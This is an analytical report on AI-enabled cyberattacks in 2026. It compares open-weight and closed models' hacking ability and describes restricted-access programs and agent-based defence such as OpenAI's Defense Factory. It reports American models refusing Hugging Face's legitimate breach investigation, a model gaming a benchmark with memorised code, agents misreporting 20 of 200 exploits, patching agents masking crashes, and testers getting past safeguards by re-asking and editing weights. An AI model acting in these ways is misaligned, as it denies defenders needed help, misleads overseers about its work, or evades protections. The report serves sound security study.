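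Both companies could be right. Attackers might use AI to save work and still break into about as many places as before. They might also make many more attempts, most of which fail. Microsoft's figures don't settle this, because they mostly describe how attackers got in. Attacks on software exposed to the internet rose from 15% to 24% of the intrusions its staff investigated, and phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages, rose from 7% to 23%. These shares could rise even if the total number of intrusions fell.

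Another possibility is that the surge came too late for the annual figures. Microsoft's reporting year ended just before JADEPUFFER and the release of ARTEX. The NCSC's ended in August, and the "marked rise" it reported began in September. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks during that year, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, still called an "unprecedented rise" in incidents "a real prospect" for the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Annual totals that could confirm or rule out a surge probably won't appear until well into 2027.

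Google, whose monthly figures are a bit more timely, found that disclosures of new flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Attackers used 22 zero-days in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. But the average for 2026 was only 11 a month. If that average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged a little over nine, which is slightly above the 2025 level. The August jump could be the start of a lasting increase or a one-month spike.

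Counts like these can mislead. A security company counts only the intrusions it detects among its own customers. Today's AI tools are easy to detect, so a switch to them could raise its count even if the true number of intrusions stayed the same. If the tools become harder to detect, the count could fall while the problem gets worse. Disclosures also go up when defenders search harder, as the companies with Mythos did.

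Counting exploits takes some care because some don't work. After a patch for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites, came out on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online. Security teams still had to spend time checking them.

Incident counts also don't reflect the size of each attack. October's theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance counts the same as a hack of a dentist's office. Total losses would be a better measure of harm, but victims often don't know what an attack cost them or don't want to publish it.

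### How can anyone tell that an attack used AI?

John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, thinks every attacker now uses AI "in some capacity". If so, you learn very little from the label "AI-enabled", because it could cover both a criminal who asks a chatbot to tidy up a phishing email and the operator of exploit_agent.

Investigators usually have to infer the AI's role from indirect evidence. In the May case, Google relied on the style of the exploit's code, which was full of tutorial-style explanations and included a severity score that the AI had apparently made up. Google was highly confident that AI had been involved, and it was probably right, but a careful criminal could have deleted those clues in a few minutes.

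The other cases also came to light partly through carelessness. Google learned about exploit_agent because somebody left a server open, and the FBI noted that researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. An attacker who hid these traces would look like any other intruder, so the public record probably misses some of the most serious uses of AI.

People can also overstate AI's role in an attack. On November 27 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, announced disruption to some of its online services. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some were still offline a week after the attack. Three days after the announcement, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the cause was a cyberattack that AI tools appeared to have enabled. IBTimes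 UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the government hadn't identified the tools and was still investigating, so for now the attack is weak evidence about AI.

An attack that clearly involved AI might still have happened without it. The NCSC thinks kits like ARTEX give attackers no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The kits make attacks cheaper, faster and more persistent. The harm AI adds therefore comes mostly from extra attacks that would otherwise have been too much trouble, and no statistic measures those directly.

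### Brockman's forecast so far

In mid-August, Brockman predicted that within months "a typical threat actor" would be able to do what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Less than four months later, attackers had done each main part of it at least once.

| What OpenAI's agents did in July | What attackers had done by early December |
|---|---|
| Broke in without human direction | exploit_agent did this to websites that lacked a recent patch |
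| Used leaked passwords and keys | Attackers do this routinely, with or without AI |
| Combined several flaws | The PaperCut attackers combined two, both already public |
| Found flaws that nobody knew about | Criminals probably did this with AI in the case Google reported in May |

No public case combines all of these, though, and typical attackers didn't do the hardest part. Google described the criminals in the May case as prominent. Microsoft found that in most campaigns people still chose the targets and ran the most complex break-ins themselves.

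By December a typical attacker with a free kit could quickly attack many organizations through weaknesses those organizations should already have fixed. Brockman was right about this, and it happened fast. He was also right that neglected systems have become more dangerous. The NCSC made a point very close to his about tech debt, writing that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that "might once have gone unnoticed for years". There are no public reports of ordinary criminals using AI to discover unknown flaws and chain them together.

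"The coming months" also has no end date, so the essay's forecast can't strictly fail. His September version, that many models would be able to get into a company's production systems, has a rough end date of mid-March 2027. On a generous reading, it has already come true, since attackers are using cheap models connected to ARTEX to get into real companies. But most of those companies had weaknesses they could have fixed, and the forecast is more interesting if it means companies that had kept up with their patches.

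Two other forecasts suggest that the stricter version may take slightly longer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, which means between mid-February and mid-May. Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking abilities like Astra's sometime in 2027. The clearest confirmation of Brockman's forecast would be an ordinary criminal group using such a model to break into a company that had installed every available patch.

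## How long will defenders have better models than attackers, and which defenders get them?

Defenders have a head start because OpenAI and Anthropic let only vetted customers use the models that are best at hacking, and the open-weight models that anyone can download aren't as good. Most measurements put open-weight models four to seven months behind. But this lead does little to help defenders without access, and in July American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in that prompted Brockman's essay.

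### How far behind are open-weight models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made the most detailed measurement in July 2026, when it compared two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models, which people can use only through their makers' services. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model that had done about as well, then counted the months between their release dates.

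AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as code-breaking and attacking websites. A technically minded beginner could usually solve 18 of the tasks, while eight require more than ten years of security experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated company network with a 32-step attack route.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model that did about as well | Lag |
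|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI sums this up as a lag of four to seven months, which leaves out V4-Pro's poor result on the network. That's reasonable, since an attacker can pick the better model. The lag was six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it seems to have shortened.

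The network result is the weaker evidence because AISI has only a few simulated networks. When a model stalls partway through, AISI also can't tell whether the next step was too hard or the model lost track of a long plan.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices, so real costs may differ. At those prices, an attacker could make about 70 full-length runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but that would help only against targets weak enough for V4-Pro to get through occasionally.

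Safeguards barely slowed the testers down. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, so they asked again until it agreed.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't tune its setup to suit them. Attackers can do that tuning, and good software around a model can make up for some of the model's weakness. Hacktron, a security company, tested eight models in its own flaw-finding system on 15 vulnerabilities that a web application's developers had already fixed. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini concluded in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that open-weight models still trail, but by a narrow margin that is shrinking fast. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Aisle, another security company, claimed in June that its agents beat Mythos in several tests. Both companies sell this kind of software, so their results deserve some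 caution.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with AISI that the lag is short, and it also rated GLM-5.2 as equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking. Microsoft reports that open-weight models are seven months behind at orchestrating attacks. That estimate may not be independent of AISI's, since Help Net Security's summary mentions a test with a 32-step attack chain, and AISI's test also has 32 steps.

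All these comparisons were between open-weight models and closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

The first evidence came within weeks. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with the weights to follow by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the model's results on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The hardest goal is to use a flaw to run any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 never did this, while the leading American models, with their safeguards off, did it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

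On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 finished the whole route once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. So the lag was short for a first success but much longer for reliable success.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for Kimi K3's weak exploit-writing. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying Claude's answers would get few good examples of hacking. If this explanation is right, restricting closed models also helps keep open-weight models behind.

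Closed models can keep their advantage over open-weight models even if the lag in months shrinks. If closed models' time horizon (the length of hacking problem they can solve) doubles every *D* months, and open-weight models are *L* months behind, the closed models can handle problems 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. With the 2025 lag of about eight months and AISI's old doubling time of eight months, that ratio is 2. With a lag of five and a half months and the newer doubling time of 4.7 months, it is 2.25. By this rough measure, the best closed models were at least as far ahead in mid-2026 as in 2025, but defenders had less time to install fixes before attackers had equally capable models.

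### The model due at the end of August

Brockman correctly expected the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to be released at the end of August, and he expected it to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced the model on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Zhipu published the weights on August 25, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

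In Zhipu's tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best models at finding flaws but was worse at exploiting them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where a model must find and confirm known flaws in source code, fractionally ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Baptista and Chen add a timed test in which GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

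That split favors defenders a little, because they mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. But the CyberGym score may overstate GLM-5.3's ability. The security company Irregular asked the model to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model used memorized code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. High scores on well-known code are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a model can find new flaws in a company's private software.

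Restrictions on closed models may not keep open-weight models behind, because a company can improve its own model's hacking skills without copying a restricted model's answers. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of tasks, including hacking tasks, and rewarding it when it succeeded. The ExploitBench score more than doubled in about two months.

Outside testers disagree about how far behind GLM-5.3 is. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) gives the shortest estimate, saying that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos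 Preview on April 7, so on that test an open-weight model nearly matched it after about four and a half months, though by then Anthropic had the stronger Mythos 5.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research organization Epoch AI, combines several tests and estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months. Irregular's results suggest a lag of about eight months. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to show the same progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. As in AISI's tests, the open-weight model seems further behind on long attacks than on single exploits.

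Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favors restricting such models, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues, and Epoch AI ranks it first too. In general ability, Epoch finds that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by an average of only four months in 2026. Something seems to hold open-weight models back in hacking in particular, and restricted access to the best closed models may be part of the reason.

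GLM-5.3 is already good enough for many attacks. Anthropic's researchers gave its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. Kumari reports that the model combined the two flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into exploits, for about $1,000 per exploit, before users had received the fixes.

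The safeguards wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They also weakened the model's refusals by altering its weights directly, which left most of its other abilities intact.

Brockman's claim that GLM-5.3 would accelerate attacks is harder to check. Attackers using ARTEX mostly connect it to cheap Chinese models, but they had started by August, so the earliest attacks probably used an older model. According to Axios, security researchers had also found open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government before Zhipu published the weights. The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that began just after the release. That fits Brockman's forecast, but ARTEX was spreading at the same time, and the public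 accounts point to Chinese models as a group more than to GLM-5.3.

A company that applied for OpenAI's restricted models the day Brockman's essay appeared had little more than a week before the weights came out. The essay's image of a single window is a bit misleading, though, because each new closed model gives the defenders who have it a fresh lead. But the time to fix the flaws that a model of a given ability can find does run out.

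The next such deadline may fall around March or April 2027. GPT-6 Astra, which was new in September, could solve Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, but GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't. Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, Help Net Security reports. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model would be able to solve Zero Energy by then.

### Who gets the restricted models

OpenAI was planning its restrictions by December 2025. Its models' scores on hacking contests had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the company expected some future models to help with complex intrusions or new zero-day exploits. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets vetted users do security work that the ordinary models refuse to help with.

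Anthropic restricted access much more tightly. It withheld Mythos Preview from sale and launched Project Glasswing on the same day, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic expected other models to gain the same abilities, so it wanted defenders of critical software to use Mythos Preview first. Anthropic has since kept a version of this policy. According to Baptista and Chen, only vetted organizations can use Mythos 5, which is Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

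OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published nine days after Glasswing began, that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The first members it named were mostly large banks and technology and security companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and CrowdStrike. It also committed $10 million in credits for its models, with the first grants going to companies that secure open-source software or do vulnerability research.

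Daybreak followed in May. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that it had three levels at launch. Ordinary GPT-5.5 was for general work, and the same model with trusted access was for most defensive jobs, such as reviewing code and analyzing malware. A more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialists whom clients pay to attack the clients' own systems. OpenAI loosened that model's restrictions further in June, according to Axios.

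By August Daybreak had a tier for defensive work, called Blue. Brockman advises companies to get their teams approved for it before they need it, so they can investigate a break-in immediately. The other tier, Red, offers advanced or unreleased models for authorized attacks. In November OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers. The Vanguard USA, drawing on reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most hacking tasks, including ones Astra doesn't refuse.

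OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and its $1 billion commitment should bring in more. OpenAI also lists several public bodies among its users. NATO's communications agency has processed up to 300 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) in a month. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland have access, and Ukraine uses Daybreak to protect civilian systems. ENISA and Poland's computer emergency response team have both found flaws that software makers then fixed. These examples come from OpenAI, which has little reason to publicize failures, but they show access has spread well beyond a few American companies.

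The two policies are more alike than their slogans, because OpenAI also releases its strongest hacking model to a small group first. Anthropic points out that professional security testers routinely write exploits and move from one machine to the next. Whether this is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which a model can't reliably judge from a request, so both companies have to vet people.

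The longer the list of approved users, the more likely it is that a criminal gets approved or steals an approved user's account. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added identity and account security requirements, along with more monitoring and more frequent check-ins when a request involves high-risk behavior. But a short list leaves out people who find many of the flaws, like the outside researchers in Mosk's comparison. Defenders probably gain more from OpenAI's broader approach, as long as its vetting keeps up with the longer list.

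### The defenders left out

American frontier models refused to help Hugging Face analyze the traces of the July attack. It used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. Logs from a break-in are full of attack commands and stolen passwords, which would presumably trigger a safeguard built to catch hackers, whoever sent them. Hugging Face faced these safeguards even though OpenAI's were off for the agents that carried out the attack.

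Brockman's advice to get approved in advance would have solved much of this problem, but it helps less when a small company first hears about trusted access during a break-in. Even an approved defender might prefer to run the investigation on its own computers. AISI notes that an open-weight model can run without sending data to its maker, and that the maker can't change or discontinue it.

Some security researchers among the approved defenders also complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. These attackers can ask for a working exploit, while defenders may have to prove that a flaw is real without one.

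When a model openly refuses a request, the defender at least knows to try something else. Pedhapati and colleagues worry more about hidden guardrails, which make a model perform worse on security work without the user's knowledge, so that an older version sometimes outperforms a newer one. A team that scans its code with such a model might wrongly conclude that the code is safe.

Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. A hospital in Brazil or a bank in India that builds its defense on an American model now risks losing it because of a decision it has no say in. A downloaded open-weight model doesn't carry that risk, although it may be six months behind.

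### Should companies release these models?

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, is hopeful after the break-in because an open-weight model helped his company defend itself. He argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Zhipu makes a similar argument for GLM-5.3, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". Both companies have a commercial interest in open models, which Hugging Face distributes and Zhipu makes. But they are right about access. Attackers will use whatever model they can get, and without open-weight models, the defenders whom American companies exclude would have little to defend themselves with.

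Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, calls Delangue's view overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he argues that companies shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Hugging Face is a weak counterexample, since it employs some of the people best able to start using a new model overnight.

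An open-weight release is also permanent. If OpenAI discovers that a criminal is using Daybreak, it can close the account, and if a safeguard fails, it can fix it for everyone. AISI stresses that the maker of an open-weight model loses these options for good, because anyone can remove the safeguards and share copies. Zhipu acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified GLM-5.3, according to Axios. Zhipu's two weeks of testing could reveal a danger, but that was far too little time for the world to fix the flaws the model can find.

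The release of GLM-5.3 also adds little for the organizations in Daybreak or Glasswing, which already have better models, but it may give criminals whom those programs would reject the best model available to them. That makes the release look like a bad trade unless the excluded defenders are numerous, which they certainly are, and able to use the model well. Better vetting, quicker approval and fewer false refusals would help many of these defenders without giving attackers anything, but wouldn't help those who can't rely on an American supplier.

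The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks the debate pays too much attention to the very best models. His *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. A private agent that helps a little with everything could transform it by letting one person manage a team of hacking agents "between trips to the coffee machine". Nobody at an AI company can watch that work or shut it down. ARTEX supports this view, since cheap models and familiar weaknesses have been enough for its users. If Saxe is right, the months by which attackers' models lag no longer protect organizations with old, unpatched systems, and mainly protect those that have dealt with the basics.

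American policy has mostly concerned closed models. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but doesn't yet cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models too. New American rules might discourage the next release or limit who hosts it, but they can't recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

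## How does a company defend itself with AI agents?

Most companies can get a capable model, even if OpenAI and Anthropic won't approve them for the restricted ones. To help them decide how to use it, Brockman offers a small demonstration and ten recommendations. OpenAI has since described the much larger system it built for itself.

### The test on Brockman's website

After the Hugging Face incident, Brockman asked ChatGPT Work, one of OpenAI's agents, to check the security of his personal website. The agent used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. Brockman names three. He hadn't set up the records that stop other people from forging email in his name. The site used an insecure version of jQuery, a popular library of ready-made website code. And Cloudflare, the service that receives visitors' requests, was passing them on to Amazon's servers without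 encryption.

The agent then spent about an hour on repairs. It used Brockman's browser to change the settings in Cloudflare's control panel, removed jQuery, moved the site off Amazon's servers and began phasing in the email protection.

The repairs are more impressive than the detection, since ordinary scanning tools have long been able to spot an outdated library or a missing email record. Brockman says he was only vaguely familiar with many of the settings and wouldn't have known offhand how to configure them. Many people who run small websites are in the same position, so the demonstration is useful to them.

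This example proves little about a large company. Brockman's site is static, meaning it serves ready-made pages and has no customer accounts or database behind them. He owns it, so he could approve every change himself, and hardly anyone would have minded if a repair had broken the site for an afternoon. At a bank, the agent would first have to find out which team runs the affected system, then make sure the repair didn't stop card payments. Brockman doesn't mention any independent check of the 13 issues, so the list could include false alarms or leave out something worse.

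### The ten recommendations

Two of Brockman's ten recommendations are about the organization. Leaders should commit people and money and rehearse their response to an attack, and staff should experiment, for example during a week set aside for building new tools. Two more are about equipping the security team. The team should get an agent immediately, without waiting for a company-wide rollout, and give it access to the code, settings and documentation of the most important systems. It should also give the agent "skills", which are written workflows for particular security jobs.

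Three recommendations deal with flaws that already exist. The agent scans the company's systems, starting with those that face the internet, handle logins or hold sensitive data. It works through the backlog of reports and picks out the flaws an attacker could use. For each confirmed flaw, it writes a patch and a test that would catch the flaw if it came back. Brockman also wants agents to keep new flaws out by reviewing code changes before developers add them to the product.

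The remaining two are about attacks. Agents help sort security alerts, and the company prepares for an AI-assisted investigation before it needs one, partly by getting approved for OpenAI's restricted models.

Brockman mentions measures such as separating networks and cutting back people's permissions in his account of OpenAI's own defenses, but none of his ten steps includes them. Clearing the backlog should catch many missing patches. But attackers in 2026 have mostly got in through familiar weaknesses, so a company that followed only the numbered list would miss some of his best advice.

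### How much the agent may do alone

Brockman warns companies not to start by trying to build a security center that runs itself. He wants them to expand the agent's powers in steps:

1. The agent scans one code repository (a project's store of code), or reviews alerts that staff have already resolved. It can't change anything, and a person makes every decision.
2. It gives advice on proposed code changes.
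3. It sorts live security alerts.
4. It closes some alerts by itself, but only narrowly defined kinds of false positive, meaning alarms with no real problem behind them.

Old alerts make good practice because the company already knows the answers and can count how often the agent gets them right. Starting with read-only access limits the damage if somebody hijacks the agent. Even at the fourth step, the agent can only dismiss an alarm. Dismissing a real one is still serious, since it might be the only sign of a break-in, but people make that mistake too, as OpenAI's staff did with the alert of June 27.

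OpenAI did something similar with its own agents. It decided separately how much work they could do and what they could change, so an agent could investigate many flaws without being allowed to change anything.

Brockman tells companies to keep human review "for consequential changes", and the delay he wants to remove comes before a fix reaches an engineer. Gizmodo's report that he wants agents to write patches "rather than wait for human review" is therefore misleading. Brockman doesn't define "consequential", so a company could take him to mean that trivial fixes need no review.

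OpenAI's product, a version of its own system that it began offering to customers in November, is stricter. Engineers review and test its patches before merging them into the main code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes*. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* gives the example of Ramp, a financial technology company whose agents fixed about 100 issues in six days. Ramp's own account uses the phrase "100 vulnerabilities patched with 0 humans", but according to OpenAI, people reviewed those changes too.

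### One flaw in the Defense Factory

OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and had more than 250 people find and fix flaws across more than 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI then began turning the effort into what it calls a Defense Factory, a continuous process in which agents find, check and fix vulnerabilities in five stages.

Suppose an online shop replaced the page where customers download their invoices years ago, but never switched the old one off. The old page checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor. Anyone with an account can read a stranger's invoice by changing the invoice number in the page's address.

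In the inventory stage, an agent compares the shop's cloud records, its settings and its lists of who runs each system. It finds that the old page is still reachable and links it to its code and a likely owner. People gather the records and resolve conflicts between them. The whole process could miss a system that appears in none of the records. OpenAI started fixing urgent issues before its inventory was complete, which seems sensible because few companies ever finish an inventory.

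The next step is discovery, in which an agent reads the page's code and finds that the check is missing. It is guided by a document that people have approved, which describes what the shop needs to protect and from whom. The main problem at this stage is the volume of findings. A scanning tool and an outside researcher may have already reported the same flaw, in which case it now appears three times with different descriptions. OpenAI's agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates, and the company stopped sending findings to teams until it got better at merging them. The agents' severity ratings were also too broad at first and varied with their instructions, so people checked samples and recorded the priority they would have given.

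So far the agent only suspects a flaw. For dynamic validation, it starts a disposable copy of the shop's website, creates two fake customers, logs in as one and asks for the other's invoice. If the invoice appears, the agent saves the evidence and asks for approval to file an issue. But the request can also fail because the copy lacks a database or setting the page needs, and a careless agent would then conclude that the page was safe. OpenAI had to learn to distinguish a flaw that didn't reproduce from a test that hadn't run properly, and it began with a few services it could run reliably.

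Someone now has to take responsibility for the repair. An agent searches ownership records, issue trackers and chat messages for the right team, and people handle the unclear cases. The team that built the invoice page may no longer exist, and even if the agent finds the right person, they may not read the message. At OpenAI, the acceptance rate for ownership assignments reached 90.6% after the company made its scattered records searchable by agents.

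In the final stage, verified remediation, an agent writes the missing check. It repeats the attack on a patched copy of the site and confirms that customers can still open their own invoices. An engineer reviews the patch and authorizes its release. Another test, which the company has to build itself, then checks the live site.

Patches can fail in ways the tests don't cover. The shop's patch might break an accounting program that relied on reading every invoice, or it might reach only some of the shop's servers. OpenAI found that some patches it had merged weren't running on all its systems. It added more checks on live fixes but didn't let them reopen cases automatically, because a delayed fix can look like a failed one.

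### What OpenAI's figures add up to

OpenAI doesn't say what total each of its percentages is based on. The table starts with 1,000 findings and assumes that each percentage applies to whatever passed the previous stage, and that agents write a fix for every confirmed flaw.

| Step | OpenAI's figure | Result for 1,000 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | 37% are duplicates | 630 distinct findings |
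| Reproduce them at runtime | 19.5% reproduce | 123 confirmed flaws |
| Check for false positives | 0.81% after validation | About 1 false alarm among the 123 |
| Assign owners | 90.6% accepted | 111 accepted, 12 for people to sort out |
| Fix and deploy | 0.53% rolled back | Probably no more than 1 fix undone |

On these assumptions, 1,000 findings lead to about 120 useful repairs and one unnecessary repair. Engineers who are used to many false alarms would welcome that. But if the false-positive rate applies to all 630 findings that went into validation, there would be about five false alarms instead of one. If agents could run tests for only half of the 630, they would confirm about 61 flaws.

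The biggest unknown is the 507 findings that didn't reproduce. Many were presumably false alarms, but others may be real flaws that the agent couldn't trigger or test. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many flaws it missed. If 2% of the 507 were real, about ten flaws would stay open after the company had looked at them and moved on. In the earlier 100-flaw illustration, ten remaining flaws gave even the weaker attacker a 65% chance of breaking in.

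A later project suggests that test environments explain part of the low reproduction rate. In October, OpenAI's agents reproduced 74.7% of 2,308 suspected flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). The agents used a newer model, which must have helped. But an agent can also start Linux on a virtual machine without any other services running, while a company's service often needs several others to work.

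The Linux project also showed why agents shouldn't be relied on to verify their own work. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check.

The rollback rate probably understates how often fixes go wrong, because it counts only fixes that somebody undid. If a patch breaks a minor feature, engineers may repair the feature and keep the patch, and nobody may notice a patch that only partly fixes a flaw. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) describes a review by Trail of Bits, a security company that works with OpenAI on fixing open-source software. In more than 130 merged changes, Trail of Bits found 21 regressions, which are new problems that a change introduces, or roughly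 one for every six changes, even though engineers took part in the process. Sixteen affected how the software worked, but none broke a security protection.

The Defense Factory also takes a lot of people to set up. The six-week start in OpenAI's playbook requires an executive sponsor, a delivery lead and staff from several engineering teams, and the playbook tells leaders to pause less important projects. This may suit a company like Cloudflare, which, according to the playbook, has used agents across 128 code repositories. If a hospital with three IT staff has any code of its own, it would do better to follow Brockman's advice to start with a read-only scan of one repository.

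### The AI Cyber Challenge and what followed

OpenAI chose and measured all of these figures itself, so outside tests are a useful check. The largest outside test before 2026 was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran with a sister agency for health. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours to find and fix flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source software.

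Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* gave the number planted in the final as 70, the official figure at the time, but DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now carries a correction to 63.

The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. At the event, a health official said healthcare organizations take an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability. Writing patches faster can shorten only part of that time, because a hospital also has to learn that the patch exists, check that it won't disrupt medical equipment and find a time to install it.

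In the survey paper *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the finalists' code and the competition's records and found that reliability explained most of the difference in scores. One piece of software generated about a terabyte of files, which probably helped cause two of the top three teams' systems to fail partway through the competition. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. About half of the planted flaws were easy enough for a single standard technique to find or fix, so a simple system that kept running could have finished in the top three.

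The headline numbers make the patches look more trustworthy than they were. Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler patching agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, on the planted flaws. Experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic test and judged 38% to 46% of them wrong. Some agents had stopped a crash without fixing its cause, for instance by limiting how many times a piece of code could repeat. One patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of images. Two of the more accurate finalists had error rates of 16% to 21%. The better teams tried several attacks on each patch, fed the patched program large amounts of random input, or had a model criticize the work.

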